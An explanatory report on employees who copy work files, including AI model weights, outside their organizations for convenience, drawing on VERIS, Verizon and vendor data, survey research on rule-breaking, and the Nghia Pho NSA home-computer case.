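# Convenience copying: how well-meaning staff move work data, including AI model weights, out of their organizations

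## What convenience copying is and the terms needed to discuss it

Convenience copying is the practice of knowingly moving work data outside an employer's approved systems to make work easier, with no intent to harm the employer or to profit. Typical examples are sending a spreadsheet to a private inbox or keeping a folder of client files on a home computer. The people who do it are *insiders*, the security term for anyone with legitimate access to an organization's systems or data, including contractors and business partners. Whatever their motive, their copying counts as *exfiltration*, the movement of data out of an organization's control. Any organization with confidential files has this problem. At companies that develop AI models, the files can be unusually valuable, because a trained model is itself a set of files, and a researcher may be tempted to copy one home to test over a weekend.

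### One report, three ways to lose it

Service Canada's training sheet for civil servants, *What's the big deal if…I e-mail work files*, describes an employee who must finish a report by the next morning but can't finish it at the office. Staff vote on whether the employee should email the report home just this once, email it home with a password on it, or get a manager's approval to borrow an encrypted USB key or a laptop from the department. The correct answer is to borrow the department's equipment. Service Canada treats emailing work files home as a security violation because nobody can guarantee their safety in transit or on a home computer, and it considers document passwords too easy to crack.

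The employee could also send out the same report by accident. Email programs complete addresses automatically, which can send sensitive data to the wrong person. Spitzner (2024), in *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity*, classes this as simple human error. OVIC, the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, puts attaching the wrong file in the same group. The employee could also steal the report by sending it to a personal account in order to sell it or take it to a competitor.

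These cases differ in whether the employee meant to send the data where it went and, if so, why. An employee who did not mean to send it there made an error. One who wanted to finish the report broke a rule without ill will, and one who wanted to sell the data committed theft. Purpose is much harder to determine from the outside than whether the data went where the employee intended, because the home worker and the thief may have used the same mailbox to send the same file to the same kind of address.

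### How VERIS classifies an emailed file

To record such cases consistently, many investigators use VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. It is a set of standard categories that the US telecommunications company Verizon uses in its yearly breach reports. A VERIS record has separate fields for the action, meaning what someone did, and the motive.

VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines an error as something that a person did, or left undone, incorrectly or inadvertently. This excludes deliberate acts that later prove unwise. An employee who has never read the policy and sends a report home in good faith to finish it has therefore committed misuse rather than an error, because the sending was deliberate. Misuse is the use of entrusted resources or privileges for a purpose, or in a manner, that the organization did not intend. In this case the employer wanted the report finished,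 but not in this way. Misuse also differs from hacking, because a hacker obtains access illegitimately and a misuser already had it.

The definition does not require malice. The Queensland Government, which built parts of VERIS into its own reporting standard, states in its *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) that misuse "can be malicious or non-malicious in nature". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that matches VERIS categories to a catalog of attackers' techniques, describes misuse more briefly as "unapproved use of access".

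VERIS has a separate field for motive. Its *Actor Variables* (2014) lists motives including financial or personal gain, espionage or competitive advantage, grudge, fear, ideology and convenience, with "not applicable" for unintentional acts. Analysts assign one or more motives to each person, so an incident with an employee and an outside burglar can have a separate motive entry for each person.

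The emailed report happens to be one of the worked examples in VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance*, where the action is email misuse and the motive is convenience. Uploading the document to a service such as Dropbox gets a different label, use of unapproved software, with the same motive. If the employer also requires encryption for files on outside systems, and the employee ignored that, the analyst adds "data mishandling". Applied to the cases above, the scheme gives this:

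| What the employee does | Action | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the report to a stranger by mistake | Error (misdelivery) | Not applicable |
| Emails the report to a personal account to finish it | Misuse (email misuse) | Convenience |
| Uploads the report to personal cloud storage to finish it | Misuse (use of unapproved software) | Convenience |
| Emails the report to a personal account to sell it | Misuse (email misuse) | Financial |

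Emailing the report home to finish it and emailing it home to sell it differ only in the last column.

It is unclear whether emailing a work document home counts as a breach or only an incident, so two careful analysts using the same vocabulary could count the same email differently. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) counts an event as a breach only if disclosure of data to an unauthorized party is confirmed, and treats potential exposure as an "incident". The VERIS example marks disclosure of the emailed document as "Potentially", presumably because a file in the employee's own mailbox doesn't prove that a stranger has read it. Under that coding, the email is an incident. Yet Verizon also gives an employee who emails company data to a personal account, to keep working from home, as a common example of a breach with a convenience motive.

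The term "threat actor" is neutral in VERIS, although it sounds like an accusation elsewhere. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) counts an insider as a threat actor in a breach if their policy violation helped it happen, but not if their only contribution was an honest mistake. If an employee breaks policy by copying a report to a home computer and a burglar steals the computer, the record can list both of them as threat actors.

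### Why people call it malicious, or careless

Verizon groups insider misuse under the heading "Privilege Misuse", which commentators often take to mean malice. Spitzner, writing for the security-training company SANS, explains it as Verizon's name for malicious insiders and approves of separating them from staff who make mistakes, since the two need very different handling. The distinction is sensible, but it classes the person who emailed a report home as malicious. Kiteworks' *Top 5 Data-Layer Takeaways in the Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), a brief from a company that sells file-sharing software, goes further and describes convenience as a driver of "malicious-insider breaches". That is close to a contradiction, because the employee in Verizon's own example had no malicious intent.

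Verizon's report is partly to blame for the confusion between convenience copying and malicious misuse. The 2021 edition introduces the *Privilege Misuse* pattern as the one "where the people we trust betray us", just below a list of motives that includes convenience. The 2026 edition refers to "malicious insider breaches" when discussing changes in the whole pattern, shortly before its example of a well-meaning home worker. A reader who skims will conclude that all privilege misuse is malicious, and may then buy defenses against thieves when part of the problem is staff trying to meet deadlines.

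Other classifications make the opposite mistake and treat knowing violations as carelessness. IBM's *What are insider threats?* uses "negligent insiders" for both people who bypass security controls to save time and people who email files to an outsider by mistake. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU SEI) defines an "unintentional" incident as one in which the insider unwittingly causes harm or makes it more likely. An employee who copies a file to work at home barely fits this definition, because they may not foresee the harm but know that the file has left the organization.

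Behavioral scientists at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works for the US government, object in *Our Approach* to calling every insider who means no harm negligent. They reserve that word for people who "do know and do not care", and separate them from people who make genuine mistakes and people whom an adversary has outsmarted. Convenience copying doesn't fit neatly into any of these three groups. The employee knows about the rule, or at least knows that the file is leaving the organization, but may care a good deal about the employer and judge the risk to be small.

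*Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, guidance from the British government's cyber security agency, NCSC, gives the closest description of convenience copying. It contrasts malicious insiders with staff who adopt insecure workarounds because security policy conflicts with what the business needs. It defines malice by whether someone exploits their position for unauthorized purposes. By that definition the home worker is not malicious, because they were trying to do their job.

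### Devices, accounts and the software that watches them

A *managed device* is a computer or phone that the employer configures and monitors, either because the employer owns it or because the employee has let the employer install management software on it. The employer can, for example, require a screen lock and an encrypted disk. Every other device, such as a family desktop, is unmanaged. Verizon warns that employees who work only on unmanaged personal devices can leave a gap in what the employer sees.

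A *personal account* is an email, storage or AI account that belongs to the employee and that the employer cannot inspect. In its advice on workplace rules, Verizon gives keeping company data on personal storage as a typical example of what to forbid, since an employer can set up two-factor login and encryption on its own storage but cannot count on either elsewhere. An employee can also log in to a personal account on a managed laptop, in which case the employer may see the upload but cannot see the file afterwards.

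*Egress* is network traffic leaving an organization's systems. Emailing an outside address or uploading to a cloud service produces egress, but carrying data out on a USB stick does not. NCSC names email and external storage devices as the two channels to control first, and an organization that watches only its network will miss data leaving on storage devices.

*Data-loss prevention* (DLP) software inspects data transfers and logs, warns about or blocks those that break policy. A rule might stop an attachment that contains customers' account numbers from going outside the company. Many DLP products can also leave the decision to the employee. A *coaching prompt* is a message that appears during a risky transfer, explains the policy and asks the user to reconsider. A *soft block* stops the transfer but lets the user override it, usually by typing a reason that the software logs.

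### Weights, checkpoints and quantization

*Model weights* are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's code and suitable hardware can run the model without further permission from the developer, and any monitoring or usage limits on the developer's servers would not apply to that copy.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training, sometimes with the extra state needed to resume. Developers save checkpoints to avoid losing the whole run if it crashes, and to compare versions. One model can therefore exist as many files, some of which don't look important to the person copying them.

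*Quantization* means storing weights with fewer bits each, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary USB stick. Researchers have good reasons to quantize models, chiefly to run them on smaller machines, which can include home computers.

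### Why security teams find it awkward

Access controls don't prevent convenience copying, because they limit who can open a file and the employee is allowed to open it. Verizon similarly notes that insider breaches in general are hard to detect as they happen, since the people involved are often using access that the organization gave them for their duties. An analyst opening the quarterly figures she is writing up doesn't look suspicious the way a login from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning does.

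Someone who takes work home at night is, in most respects, the sort of employee a manager wants, and a harsh response can do damage. MITRE warns that employees who were mistaken or outsmarted may feel helpless and give up on security altogether if the organization treats them as negligent. MITRE does not mention people who knew they were bending a rule, but many of them would probably react similarly or learn to hide the next copy better. NCSC suggests first asking what problem the employee is trying to solve and how the security team can help.

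Leniency is also risky, because a thief can give the same explanation. NCSC's case studies include Edward Snowden, the contractor who took a huge number of documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013. When colleagues noticed the downloading, he persuaded them it was part of his job.

Finally, the copy outlasts the task. After the employee hands in the report, the attachment stays in the personal inbox, in the downloads folder and perhaps in a forgotten automatic backup. The employee has little reason to delete it, and the employer has no way to. Closing the employee's work account does not remove it. If the employee resigns and only then misuses the file, VERIS analysts would record a "former employee", which is a category of external actor, although the file has been in the same mailbox throughout. A quarterly report becomes outdated, but a checkpoint on a home workstation will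 run as well in three years as it did when it was copied, even if newer models have surpassed it.

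## How much outgoing data is moved for convenience

Nobody knows what share of all outgoing data people move for convenience, though several datasets provide partial evidence. Convenience was the most common motive for insider misuse in Verizon's 2026 report, but insider misuse accounted for only a small part of the breaches. Together, these findings suggest that convenience motivated roughly 2% of confirmed breaches. Security software also logs millions of transfers that never become breaches, and hardly anyone records why employees made them.

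### Roughly 2% of breaches

Verizon's 2026 report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and uses cases from almost a hundred organizations, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Verizon classed 766 of the 22,624 confirmed breaches, or 3.4%, as privilege misuse. It recorded convenience as a motive in 60% of these, money in 33%, espionage and grudges in 4% each, and fun in 2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one breach can have several recorded motives.

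Sixty percent of 766 is about 460 breaches, or 2.0% of the 22,624. Employee errors, such as letters sent to the wrong person, caused 1,750 breaches in the same period, nearly four times as many. Some of the 460 involved shortcuts other than taking work home, but Verizon doesn't say how many.

This arithmetic assumes that the motive shares hold for all 766 breaches, and they may not. Verizon leaves breaches with an unknown motive out of the sample, and it doesn't give the sample size for motives. A neighboring chart, which shows the offenders' jobs, is based on only 89 breaches. The number with a known motive could be higher or lower, but it is probably at least 30, since Verizon's policy is not to publish percentages for smaller samples.

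If the 60% is also based on 89 breaches, it represents about 53 of them. Chance alone could put the true share anywhere from 50% to 70%, which would make convenience the motive in 1.7% to 2.4% of all breaches. That range is tolerable, but the 677 cases that would be missing create more uncertainty. If none of them involved convenience, its share of all breaches would fall to 0.2%, and if all of them did, it would rise to 3.2%.

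Neither extreme is likely, but the cases with missing motives are probably not a random sample either. An employee who emailed a file home to finish a report has good reason to say so. A thief will give a similar explanation or none, and the analyst may have to leave the motive blank. If so, convenience is overrepresented among the recorded motives.

### What changed since 2024

Two editions earlier, Verizon did not list convenience among the motives for misuse at all.

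| Motive for misuse | 2024 edition (854 breaches) | 2026 edition (766 breaches) |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Not listed | 60% |
| Financial | 88% | 33% |
| Espionage | 46% | 4% |
| Grudge | 6% | 4% |

The 2024 list includes motives with shares as low as 2%, so convenience was presumably rare or absent that year, even though the 2021 edition already included the category. Employees were surely already emailing files home in 2024, and it is hard to believe that money motivated them so much less by 2026.

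A better explanation is a change in who supplied the cases or how they coded them. The 2024 shares for money and espionage add up to 134%, so analysts must have assigned both motives to at least a third of the misuse breaches. In 2026 they rarely assigned two. One large contributor that codes motives in its own way could account for that difference. If a firm that investigates theft by employees stopped sending its cases, the share of convenience would jump even if employees behaved the same way.

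Verizon gives a similar warning about misuse, which fell from nearly 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition to under 4% in 2026. It attributes some of the fall to changes in its contributors and in how well they can detect and report malicious insiders. It says only that the number of convenience breaches rose this year and that it will watch whether they become a trend, and a 60% share in a single year is weak evidence of a trend.

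Misuse's share of breaches fell mostly because the dataset contains many more breaches of other kinds. The number of misuse breaches dropped by only a tenth, from 854 to 766, while the total roughly doubled, partly because Verizon began collecting more data in bulk from extortion campaigns and ransomware gangs. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware cases can be overrepresented because they are so readily available. If the total had stayed at its 2024 size, the same 460 convenience breaches would be about 4% of it instead of 2%.

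Even the figure for a single year can change between reports. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) put misuse at 6% of that edition's breaches, but the cover of the 2026 report gives 7% for 2025.

### Transfers that never become breaches

A case enters Verizon's breach dataset only if it meets several conditions, which the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue lists in an appendix to Verizon's report. The attack has to succeed, someone has to notice it, the record has to meet quality criteria, and it has to be available to a contributor. When an employee emails a work document home, often nobody notices or complains, so no investigator writes it up.

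DLP software has a much lower threshold, because it logs transfers that break a rule, whether or not they cause harm. The 2026 report draws on 4,280,149 logged events in which insiders sent data to untrusted destinations without malice. That is more than 5,000 events for every misuse breach. The ratio is only a rough indication of scale, because the events and the breaches may not come from the same organizations. Verizon says its samples of this kind of data are usually much larger and come from fewer sources.

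Unauthorized AI tools were the third most common destination, with four times the share they had a year earlier. A separate chart covers 858,440 events in which data went to AI tools. If those are part of the 4.28 million, AI tools received about a fifth of the events, although the published share may differ because Verizon tries to weight organizations equally.

The 4.28 million covers more than convenience copying, because "non-malicious" also includes accidents, such as an attachment sent to the wrong address. Verizon also doesn't explain, where it presents the numbers, how anyone established that the senders meant well, which is rarely clear from a log entry alone.

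### AI tools reached through personal accounts

Pasting a confidential document into a personal chatbot account is like emailing it home, because the employer can't inspect either account. Three companies have published figures on how common personal AI accounts are at work. Verizon's figures come from its data partners. Netskope, which sells cloud security services, uses anonymized data from customers on its platform between October 2024 and October 2025. LayerX, which sells security software for web browsers, uses data from the browsers it monitors.

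| | Verizon | Netskope | LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI at work | 45% of employees, at least every 15 days | 15% of users, monthly | Not given |
| Personal accounts | 67% of AI users | 47% of AI users | 71.6% of access to AI tools |
| Personal accounts a year earlier | 72% of AI users | 78% of AI users | Not given |

The results differ widely, though they cover nearly the same period. By Verizon's figures, about 30% of all employees use a personal AI account on a work device (67% of 45%), compared with about 7% by Netskope's. The two companies may have different kinds of customers and different lists of what counts as an AI tool. Netskope reports an average across organizations, so one with a hundred staff may count as much as one with a hundred thousand. LayerX's percentage is a share of accesses, not people, so someone who opens a chatbot thirty times a day counts for more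 than someone who opens it once.

Both companies with figures for two years found a decline in the use of personal accounts, but Netskope found a much steeper one. Over the same year, the share of AI users with an account managed by their organization rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both personal and managed accounts rose from 4% to about 9%, which Netskope takes as a sign that employers' tools still lack some convenience or feature that people want. If so, giving staff an approved account reduces the use of personal ones but doesn't end it.

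None of these percentages measures how many people leaked something. An employee who asks a personal chatbot for a recipe counts the same as one who pastes in a contract. The 45% also includes AI use "authorized or not" in Verizon's count, although LayerX describes it as the share of the workforce using unauthorized tools. The rise from 15% to 45% therefore partly reflects employers buying these tools for their staff.

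There is more agreement about what people send. Source code was by a large margin the most common type of data in Verizon's AI events, ahead of images and structured data such as tables. It made up 42% of the AI-related policy violations that Netskope recorded, followed by regulated data, such as health and financial records, at 32% and intellectual property at 16%. Programmers use these tools heavily. According to LayerX, 39% of workplace users of generative AI work in research or software development.

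Another 3.2% of Verizon's AI events, more than 27,000, involved research and technical documents. Both types of data matter for an AI developer. A researcher who pastes model code into a personal chatbot to find a bug has sent out part of what an outsider would need to run the company's weights, though the code is much less useful without the weights.

Some data can leave without anyone deciding to send it. Verizon found that in the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorized AI extensions in their browsers, and such extensions often collect what the user is viewing. An engineer who installs one to summarize articles may not realize that it can read the company's internal pages. A leak of this kind would be closer to an accident than to convenience copying, although the engineer installed the extension for convenience.

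### Personal cloud storage

In the average organization on Netskope's platform, 31% of users upload data to personal cloud applications each month, twice the share who use AI applications. Netskope says the share grew by 21% over the year, which would put it at about 26% a year earlier. The 31% covers uploads of any file, so it includes people who saved a payslip or a family photo to their own drive.

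Sixty-three percent of the organizations use DLP software to inspect uploads for rule violations. Regulated data accounted for 54% of the violations they detected, intellectual property for 22%, source code for 15%, and passwords and other access keys for 8%. These shares partly reflect what the software is good at finding, since a program can search for data with a fixed format, such as credit card numbers, more easily than data without one, such as unreleased product plans.

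Netskope also reports that 60% of insider threat incidents involve personal cloud applications. That figure describes where the data went, while Verizon's 60% for convenience describes why people broke the rules, so the match is a coincidence and neither figure confirms the other.

Netskope's 60% includes an engineer who uploads designs to a personal Google Drive before joining a competitor, but Verizon's does not. An analyst who takes a spreadsheet home on a USB stick to finish it over the weekend could count toward Verizon's 60% but would not count toward Netskope's. Netskope's figure measures how often personal cloud storage is the route, so every one of those incidents could be theft. Without knowing the motive for each incident, a security team can use the figure to decide where to put controls but not to estimate how many colleagues are stealing data.

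Netskope's data on cloud applications also leave out other ways to move files. Safetica, which sells DLP software, found in its *Data Protection Trends Report 2025* that violations were spread almost evenly among web applications (20.6%), email (20.5%) and instant messaging (19.8%). USB devices set off 36.1% of its alerts for unusual activity in the last quarter, up from the quarter before. Unusually heavy copying to a USB stick could be a backup, a theft or a presentation for a client without internet access, so Safetica's data, like Netskope's, don't show why people moved the files.

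### A few people cause many of the alerts

Verizon says many of its contributors have reported over the years that a small group of people commits a large share of policy violations. It calls this a "Misuse Pareto", after the economist Pareto's observation that a minority often accounts for most of an outcome. It doesn't give figures for the size of the group or its share of violations.

For AI tools, Netskope reports that in an average month at the average organization, 3% of AI users commit a total of 223 detected violations. In the quarter of organizations with the most incidents, the figures are 13% and 2,100. The number of violations per person depends on the size of the organization. Suppose two hypothetical companies each have 223 violations a month, and 15% of their staff use AI. The company with 10,000 staff has 1,500 AI users, of whom 45 commit about five violations each. In the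 company with 1,000 staff, four or five people would have to commit about fifty each.

The 3% are the people the software caught in a given month, and next month's 3% may be different people. Over a year, the share of AI users with at least one violation could be several times higher. People who use AI more can also accumulate more violations even if they are no more reckless. A programmer who asks a chatbot about code all day will set off more alerts than a receptionist who uses it to polish one letter, even if the receptionist cares less about the rules. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) treats the rise of AI "power users" as a risk for companies, but heavy use is not in itself a policy violation.

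A security team still benefits when a few dozen people cause most of the alerts, because someone can talk to them and find out what they are trying to do. That is impractical with a third of the workforce. Some of these few dozen people will need an approved tool, and their alerts should fall once they have it.

Detected AI violations have grown more slowly than AI use. Over the year, they doubled in the average organization, while users tripled and prompts grew sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, so detected violations per prompt fell by about two thirds. Netskope argues that the real exposure is higher than the count, because half of organizations have no enforceable data protection policies for AI tools. That is a good reason to think the count is too low in any given year, but it would explain the slower growth only if the gap in coverage had widened, and Netskope gives no earlier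 figure for coverage. Perhaps people have begun to use chatbots for more things that have nothing to do with confidential data.

### What surveys and cost estimates add

The antivirus company Kaspersky surveyed people who deal with cyber incidents. ITPro's *One quarter of all data breaches due to employees swerving security policies* reports that, in the survey, 26% of incidents over two years followed a violation of security procedures by staff, and 38% came from accidental error. Employees had intentionally used unauthorized devices to access sensitive data at 12% of the organizations. ITPro also gives 12% for sending sensitive information to a personal email address, but doesn't make clear whether this is 12% of businesses or 12% of their employees.

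The survey's 26% is nearly eight times Verizon's share for misuse. Part of the difference must come from the definitions, since the survey covers incidents of any kind and Verizon's share is based on confirmed disclosures. The survey also relies on what respondents remember and whom they blame.

ITPro also reports that staff committed 20% of "malicious actions" for personal gain, and it infers that some of the other deliberate violations came from people avoiding tedious procedures. That may well be true, but the 20% figure is not evidence for it, because a malicious act without personal gain could be revenge, and avoiding a tedious procedure is not malicious.

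Cost estimates have the same problem with categories. DTEX, which sells insider-risk management software, commissioned a study from the Ponemon Institute, which interviewed 8,750 IT and security practitioners at 354 organizations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, the average organization lost $19.5 million to insider incidents in a year, including $10.3 million (53%) from negligence and mistakes. Malicious incidents cost $4.7 million, which the article gives as 27% of the total, though it is about 24%.

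The study puts ignoring a warning from the IT department in the same category as pressing the wrong button, so the 53% presumably mixes convenience copying with accidents, as IBM's "negligent insiders" label does. The figure is also a share of money, so it doesn't show how often people copy files for convenience. One expensive accident can outweigh a thousand harmless emails.

### Alerts and gigabytes

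A lot of work data leaves for convenience, in the sense that many well-meaning employees send some of it to places where it shouldn't be. Employees routinely use personal storage and AI accounts on work devices, and most who do so are presumably not stealing. The reasons they give for working this way also suggest convenience. No source here shows that most outgoing data leaves for convenience, because none of them counts all transfers and records the reason for each.

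Breach data could overstate or understate the share of cases in which staff moved data for convenience. Theft may be underrepresented among detected cases because thieves hide what they do, while people finishing a report mostly don't. Convenience may be underrepresented because a manager who finds a well-meant email to a private inbox may ask the employee to delete it and do nothing more. The data also depends on where companies look. Verizon recommends reviewing the activity of people with access to the most sensitive data when they resign, and says this has caught numerous breaches in its dataset. Companies that do this will find more of what departing staff take, but no more of what other staff send home.

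None of the sources measures how much data moved, either. They count breaches, alerts, people or dollars, so a pasted paragraph can count as much as an entire archive. If each of Netskope's 223 monthly violations contained ten kilobytes of text, they would total about two megabytes. A single 140-gigabyte model checkpoint is more than 60,000 times as large, but copying it would be logged as one event.

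An AI company could therefore have few alerts in the month it lost its most valuable file. Industry figures don't help in judging how likely that is, because Verizon and Netskope don't report model weights as a category of data. A DLP product might classify a checkpoint as intellectual property, or let it pass as a large file of numbers that matches no rule.

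## Why staff take work home and how home copies get stolen

Transfer logs rarely show why someone copied a file, so researchers who study motives rely mostly on questionnaires, in which employees report what they would do and what they think about it. The best evidence of what happens to the copy afterwards comes from court papers, regulators and security companies.

### What makes people willing to break the rule

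Guo, Yuan, Archer and Connelly (2011), in *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace*, describe rule-breaking that is deliberate and voluntary, benefits the person who does it and may cause damage, but is not malicious. Convenience copying fits that description, as do other violations such as writing a password on a sticky note. The researchers surveyed about 300 people who used computers at work and measured their intention to commit such violations.

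They analyzed the answers with a model from social psychology, in which people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act and on the results they expect from it. Some of those results are practical, such as finishing sooner. Others concern what colleagues consider normal, or whether the act fits the sort of person the employee wants to be. Applied to someone who is thinking of emailing a report home, the findings look like this:

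| Factor | What the employee might think | Effect on intention |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the job | "I can finish by morning" | Raised it |
| Norms of the workgroup | "Everyone on my team does this" | Raised it |
| Match with self-image | "I'm someone who gets things done" | Raised it |
| Perceived security risk | "Someone could get into my home computer" | Lowered it |
| Attitude to the security policy | "The policy makes sense" | Not significant |
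| Expected punishment | "I could get into trouble" | Not significant |

The last two rows are awkward for security departments, which often rely on written policies and the threat of discipline. An employee can think the policy is sensible and still email the report home, much as a driver who approves of speed limits can speed when late for a train.

The survey measured what people said they intended, which may differ from what they do. People may also underestimate how much the fear of punishment affects them, and a sample of 300 can miss a small effect. But the result is plausible for copying, because employers notice few copies and punish people for even fewer.

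Employees are probably worst at judging the risk of theft. Someone who emails a report home thinks about that evening, when a thief is very unlikely to read the file, and not about the years it may then stay in the mailbox.

### Excuses and the feeling of ownership

People who break a rule they accept usually have an explanation ready. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described the excuses that let young offenders break the law without rejecting it. Siponen and Vance's *Neutralization* (2010) applied the idea, with some later additions, to office security. Someone taking a report home could say that the deadline left no choice, that the team was depending on it, that nobody got hurt, or that a month of late nights had earned them an exception. They could also blame the people who wrote such an impractical rule.

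Siponen and Vance gave employees short scenarios in which someone breaks a security policy and asked whether they would do the same. Those who accepted such excuses were much more likely to say yes. The threat of sanctions had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for the excuses, which agrees with Guo and colleagues. A questionnaire can't establish whether the excuse comes before the decision or justifies it afterwards. If it comes before, a company could weaken it by addressing it in advance, for example by telling staff whom to call when a deadline conflicts with a rule.

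Some employees don't feel they need an excuse to take a file home, because they regard it as partly theirs. *Toward a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* (Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, 2001) argues that people come to feel something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it intimately and putting a lot of themselves into it. A researcher who has spent four months training a model has done all three, regardless of who owns the weights under the employment contract.

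The security company Symantec surveyed more than 3,000 employees in six countries for *What's Yours Is Mine* (2013). Forty-four percent thought that a developer who writes source code for a company has some ownership of it, and 62% thought it was acceptable to move work documents to personal devices or online file-sharing services. Most of those who had moved files never deleted them. Symantec sold software to prevent such copying, and the survey is old, but the results suggest that many staff don't see it as a violation. This attitude probably also encourages people to keep files when they change jobs.

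### Working from home

In March 2020 employers sent millions of office workers home at once, which was a rough natural experiment. Digital Guardian, which sells data loss prevention software, compared the activity of about 200 customers before and after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Its *DG Data Trends Report* (2020) found that the volume of data going to USB devices rose by 123%. The volume leaving by all routes, including email and cloud storage, was 80% higher in the first month than before.

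The increase is large, but it doesn't measure rule-breaking, because many managers told staff to take what they needed. A department that copies its shared folders once before the office closes can also double a month's volume. The comparison covers only the first weeks, so it can't show whether people kept copying at the new rate.

In *The State of Data Loss Prevention 2020*, the email security company Tessian reported that 48% of employees felt less likely to follow safe data practices at home. The survey dates from the early months of the pandemic and measured only how employees felt. More recent figures cover other things. In 2025, Netskope found that nearly a third of users upload to personal cloud applications each month, but it compared this figure only with the previous year's. It is therefore hard to say how much of today's copying began with the pandemic.

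Working away from the office can lead to copying in at least three ways, and an employer needs to know which one applies.

Slow remote access is mostly a problem for people who work with large files. Downloading a 140-gigabyte model checkpoint at 100 megabits per second takes a little over three hours without interruption. Writing the same file to a USB drive at 100 megabytes per second takes 23 minutes. A researcher who has lost two downloads to a dropped connection will be tempted to use the drive. The employer can remove this temptation by letting people work remotely on a machine next to the data, so that the connection carries only the screen image.

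Other employees have no approved device to work on. Service Canada's model answer is to borrow an encrypted USB key or a laptop from the department, which helps only if the department has one to lend. Even technology companies can take years to equip everyone. The password company LastPass did not finish giving company-owned mobile devices to all its employees until the end of 2024.

Habit is harder to remove, because it persists after the equipment arrives. People use the computer with the big monitor and the account they are already logged in to. Netskope's finding that about 9% of AI users have both a managed and a personal account suggests that habit plays some part. Verizon's 2025 edition, which DomainTools summarizes, suggests the same. It found that 72% of AI users had personal accounts and another 17% signed in with a work address that bypassed the company's login system, which leaves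 about 11% who signed in the way an employer would want. Some of the others had no company account to use, so habit explains only part of these figures. An employer can estimate how much by checking whether the copying continues once staff have a fast connection and a good laptop.

### From a home copy to a theft

Suppose an employee has copied a design document to a family desktop, and nobody is looking for it. The computer also holds games, a film server and a few programs from doubtful sources. One day someone in the household installs a cracked program that contains malware, or an attacker gets in through a program that nobody has updated for two years.

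The malware can now read whatever the user can read. It can copy the document, record keystrokes, and take the browser's saved passwords and cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to websites. If the employee opens a work account on the same machine, the attacker may be able to get into that account too. The employer's security team doesn't monitor the desktop, so at most it might notice an unfamiliar login some weeks later.

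### Nghia Pho's home computer

Nghia Hoang Pho joined the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2006 as a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the unit that broke into foreign computer networks. According to his plea agreement, summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*, he took home Top Secret material, on paper and in digital form, from 2010 until March 2015 and kept it in several places around his Maryland house. He had received training on the rules and knew he was breaking them.

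In a letter to the court, quoted in emptywheel's blog post *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018), Pho wrote that he needed extra time and material at home to write a good performance assessment and win a promotion. He planned to retire within a few years and wanted a higher salary first, since federal pensions depend on an employee's three best-paid years. The wish for promotion, he wrote, "made me blind to violate the security policy of the Agency". The Associated Press (2018) reported that he also told the judge he had wanted to work from home.

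Prosecutors did not believe this was his only reason. They pointed out that nobody needs five years of classified files for an annual review, and that some of the material had nothing to do with his work. These are strong objections, but they don't show that he had a worse motive. Pho pleaded guilty to keeping the material, and his lawyer said he had never tried to pass it on. He may have started with a review in mind and continued because he had got used to having the files at home.

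Before Pho's name was public, a source told the Washington Post that the employee had acted without malice and needed the tools to do his job. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced, objecting in *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* (2017) that people with clearances are told repeatedly not to take classified material home. That is a good reason to doubt that the employee was ignorant of the rule, but a weaker reason to doubt that he acted for convenience, because people who copy for convenience usually know the rule. Pho admitted that he knew it.

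The fullest account of what happened on the home computer comes from Kaspersky Lab, the Russian company whose antivirus software was installed on it. Its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* does not name the user and places the machine only in the Baltimore area. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) identifies it as Pho's. The match isn't perfect, since the first press reports described a contractor and dated the events to 2015, while Pho was an employee and Kaspersky's records are from 2014. Kaspersky attributes the difference in dates to a mix-up by the journalists' sources.

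According to Kaspersky, the user plugged in one or more removable drives in September 2014. Kaspersky was then hunting for hacking tools by what it called the Equation Group, which the press has linked to the NSA. Its antivirus software recognized some of the files as Equation malware and automatically uploaded them for analysis, as it did with suspicious files from any customer. One was a compressed archive that also contained what appeared to be source code and four Word documents with classification markings. An analyst told the chief executive, who ordered the archive's deletion.

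A second problem followed on October 4, when the user, who wrote hacking tools for a living and kept them on this computer, ran a pirated copy of Microsoft Office with a backdoor hidden in its installer. Kaspersky infers that the antivirus was off at the time, because it would have stopped the program. Once the antivirus was running again, it repeatedly blocked the backdoor's attempts to contact its server. Over two months it also raised 121 other alerts, many for adware and malware unrelated to the NSA.

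It is less clear who ended up with the files. Newspapers had alleged that Russian hackers used Kaspersky's software to find them, and the company admitted that it had taken the code (Reuters, *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code*, 2017). Kaspersky says it found no sign that the archive left its network, but it was defending its reputation, and outsiders can't check a deleted file. Dark Reading blames Russian state-sponsored hackers for the theft. The backdoor was for sale on criminal forums, and someone giving an address in China had registered its control servers. Other intruders could also have been on the machine.

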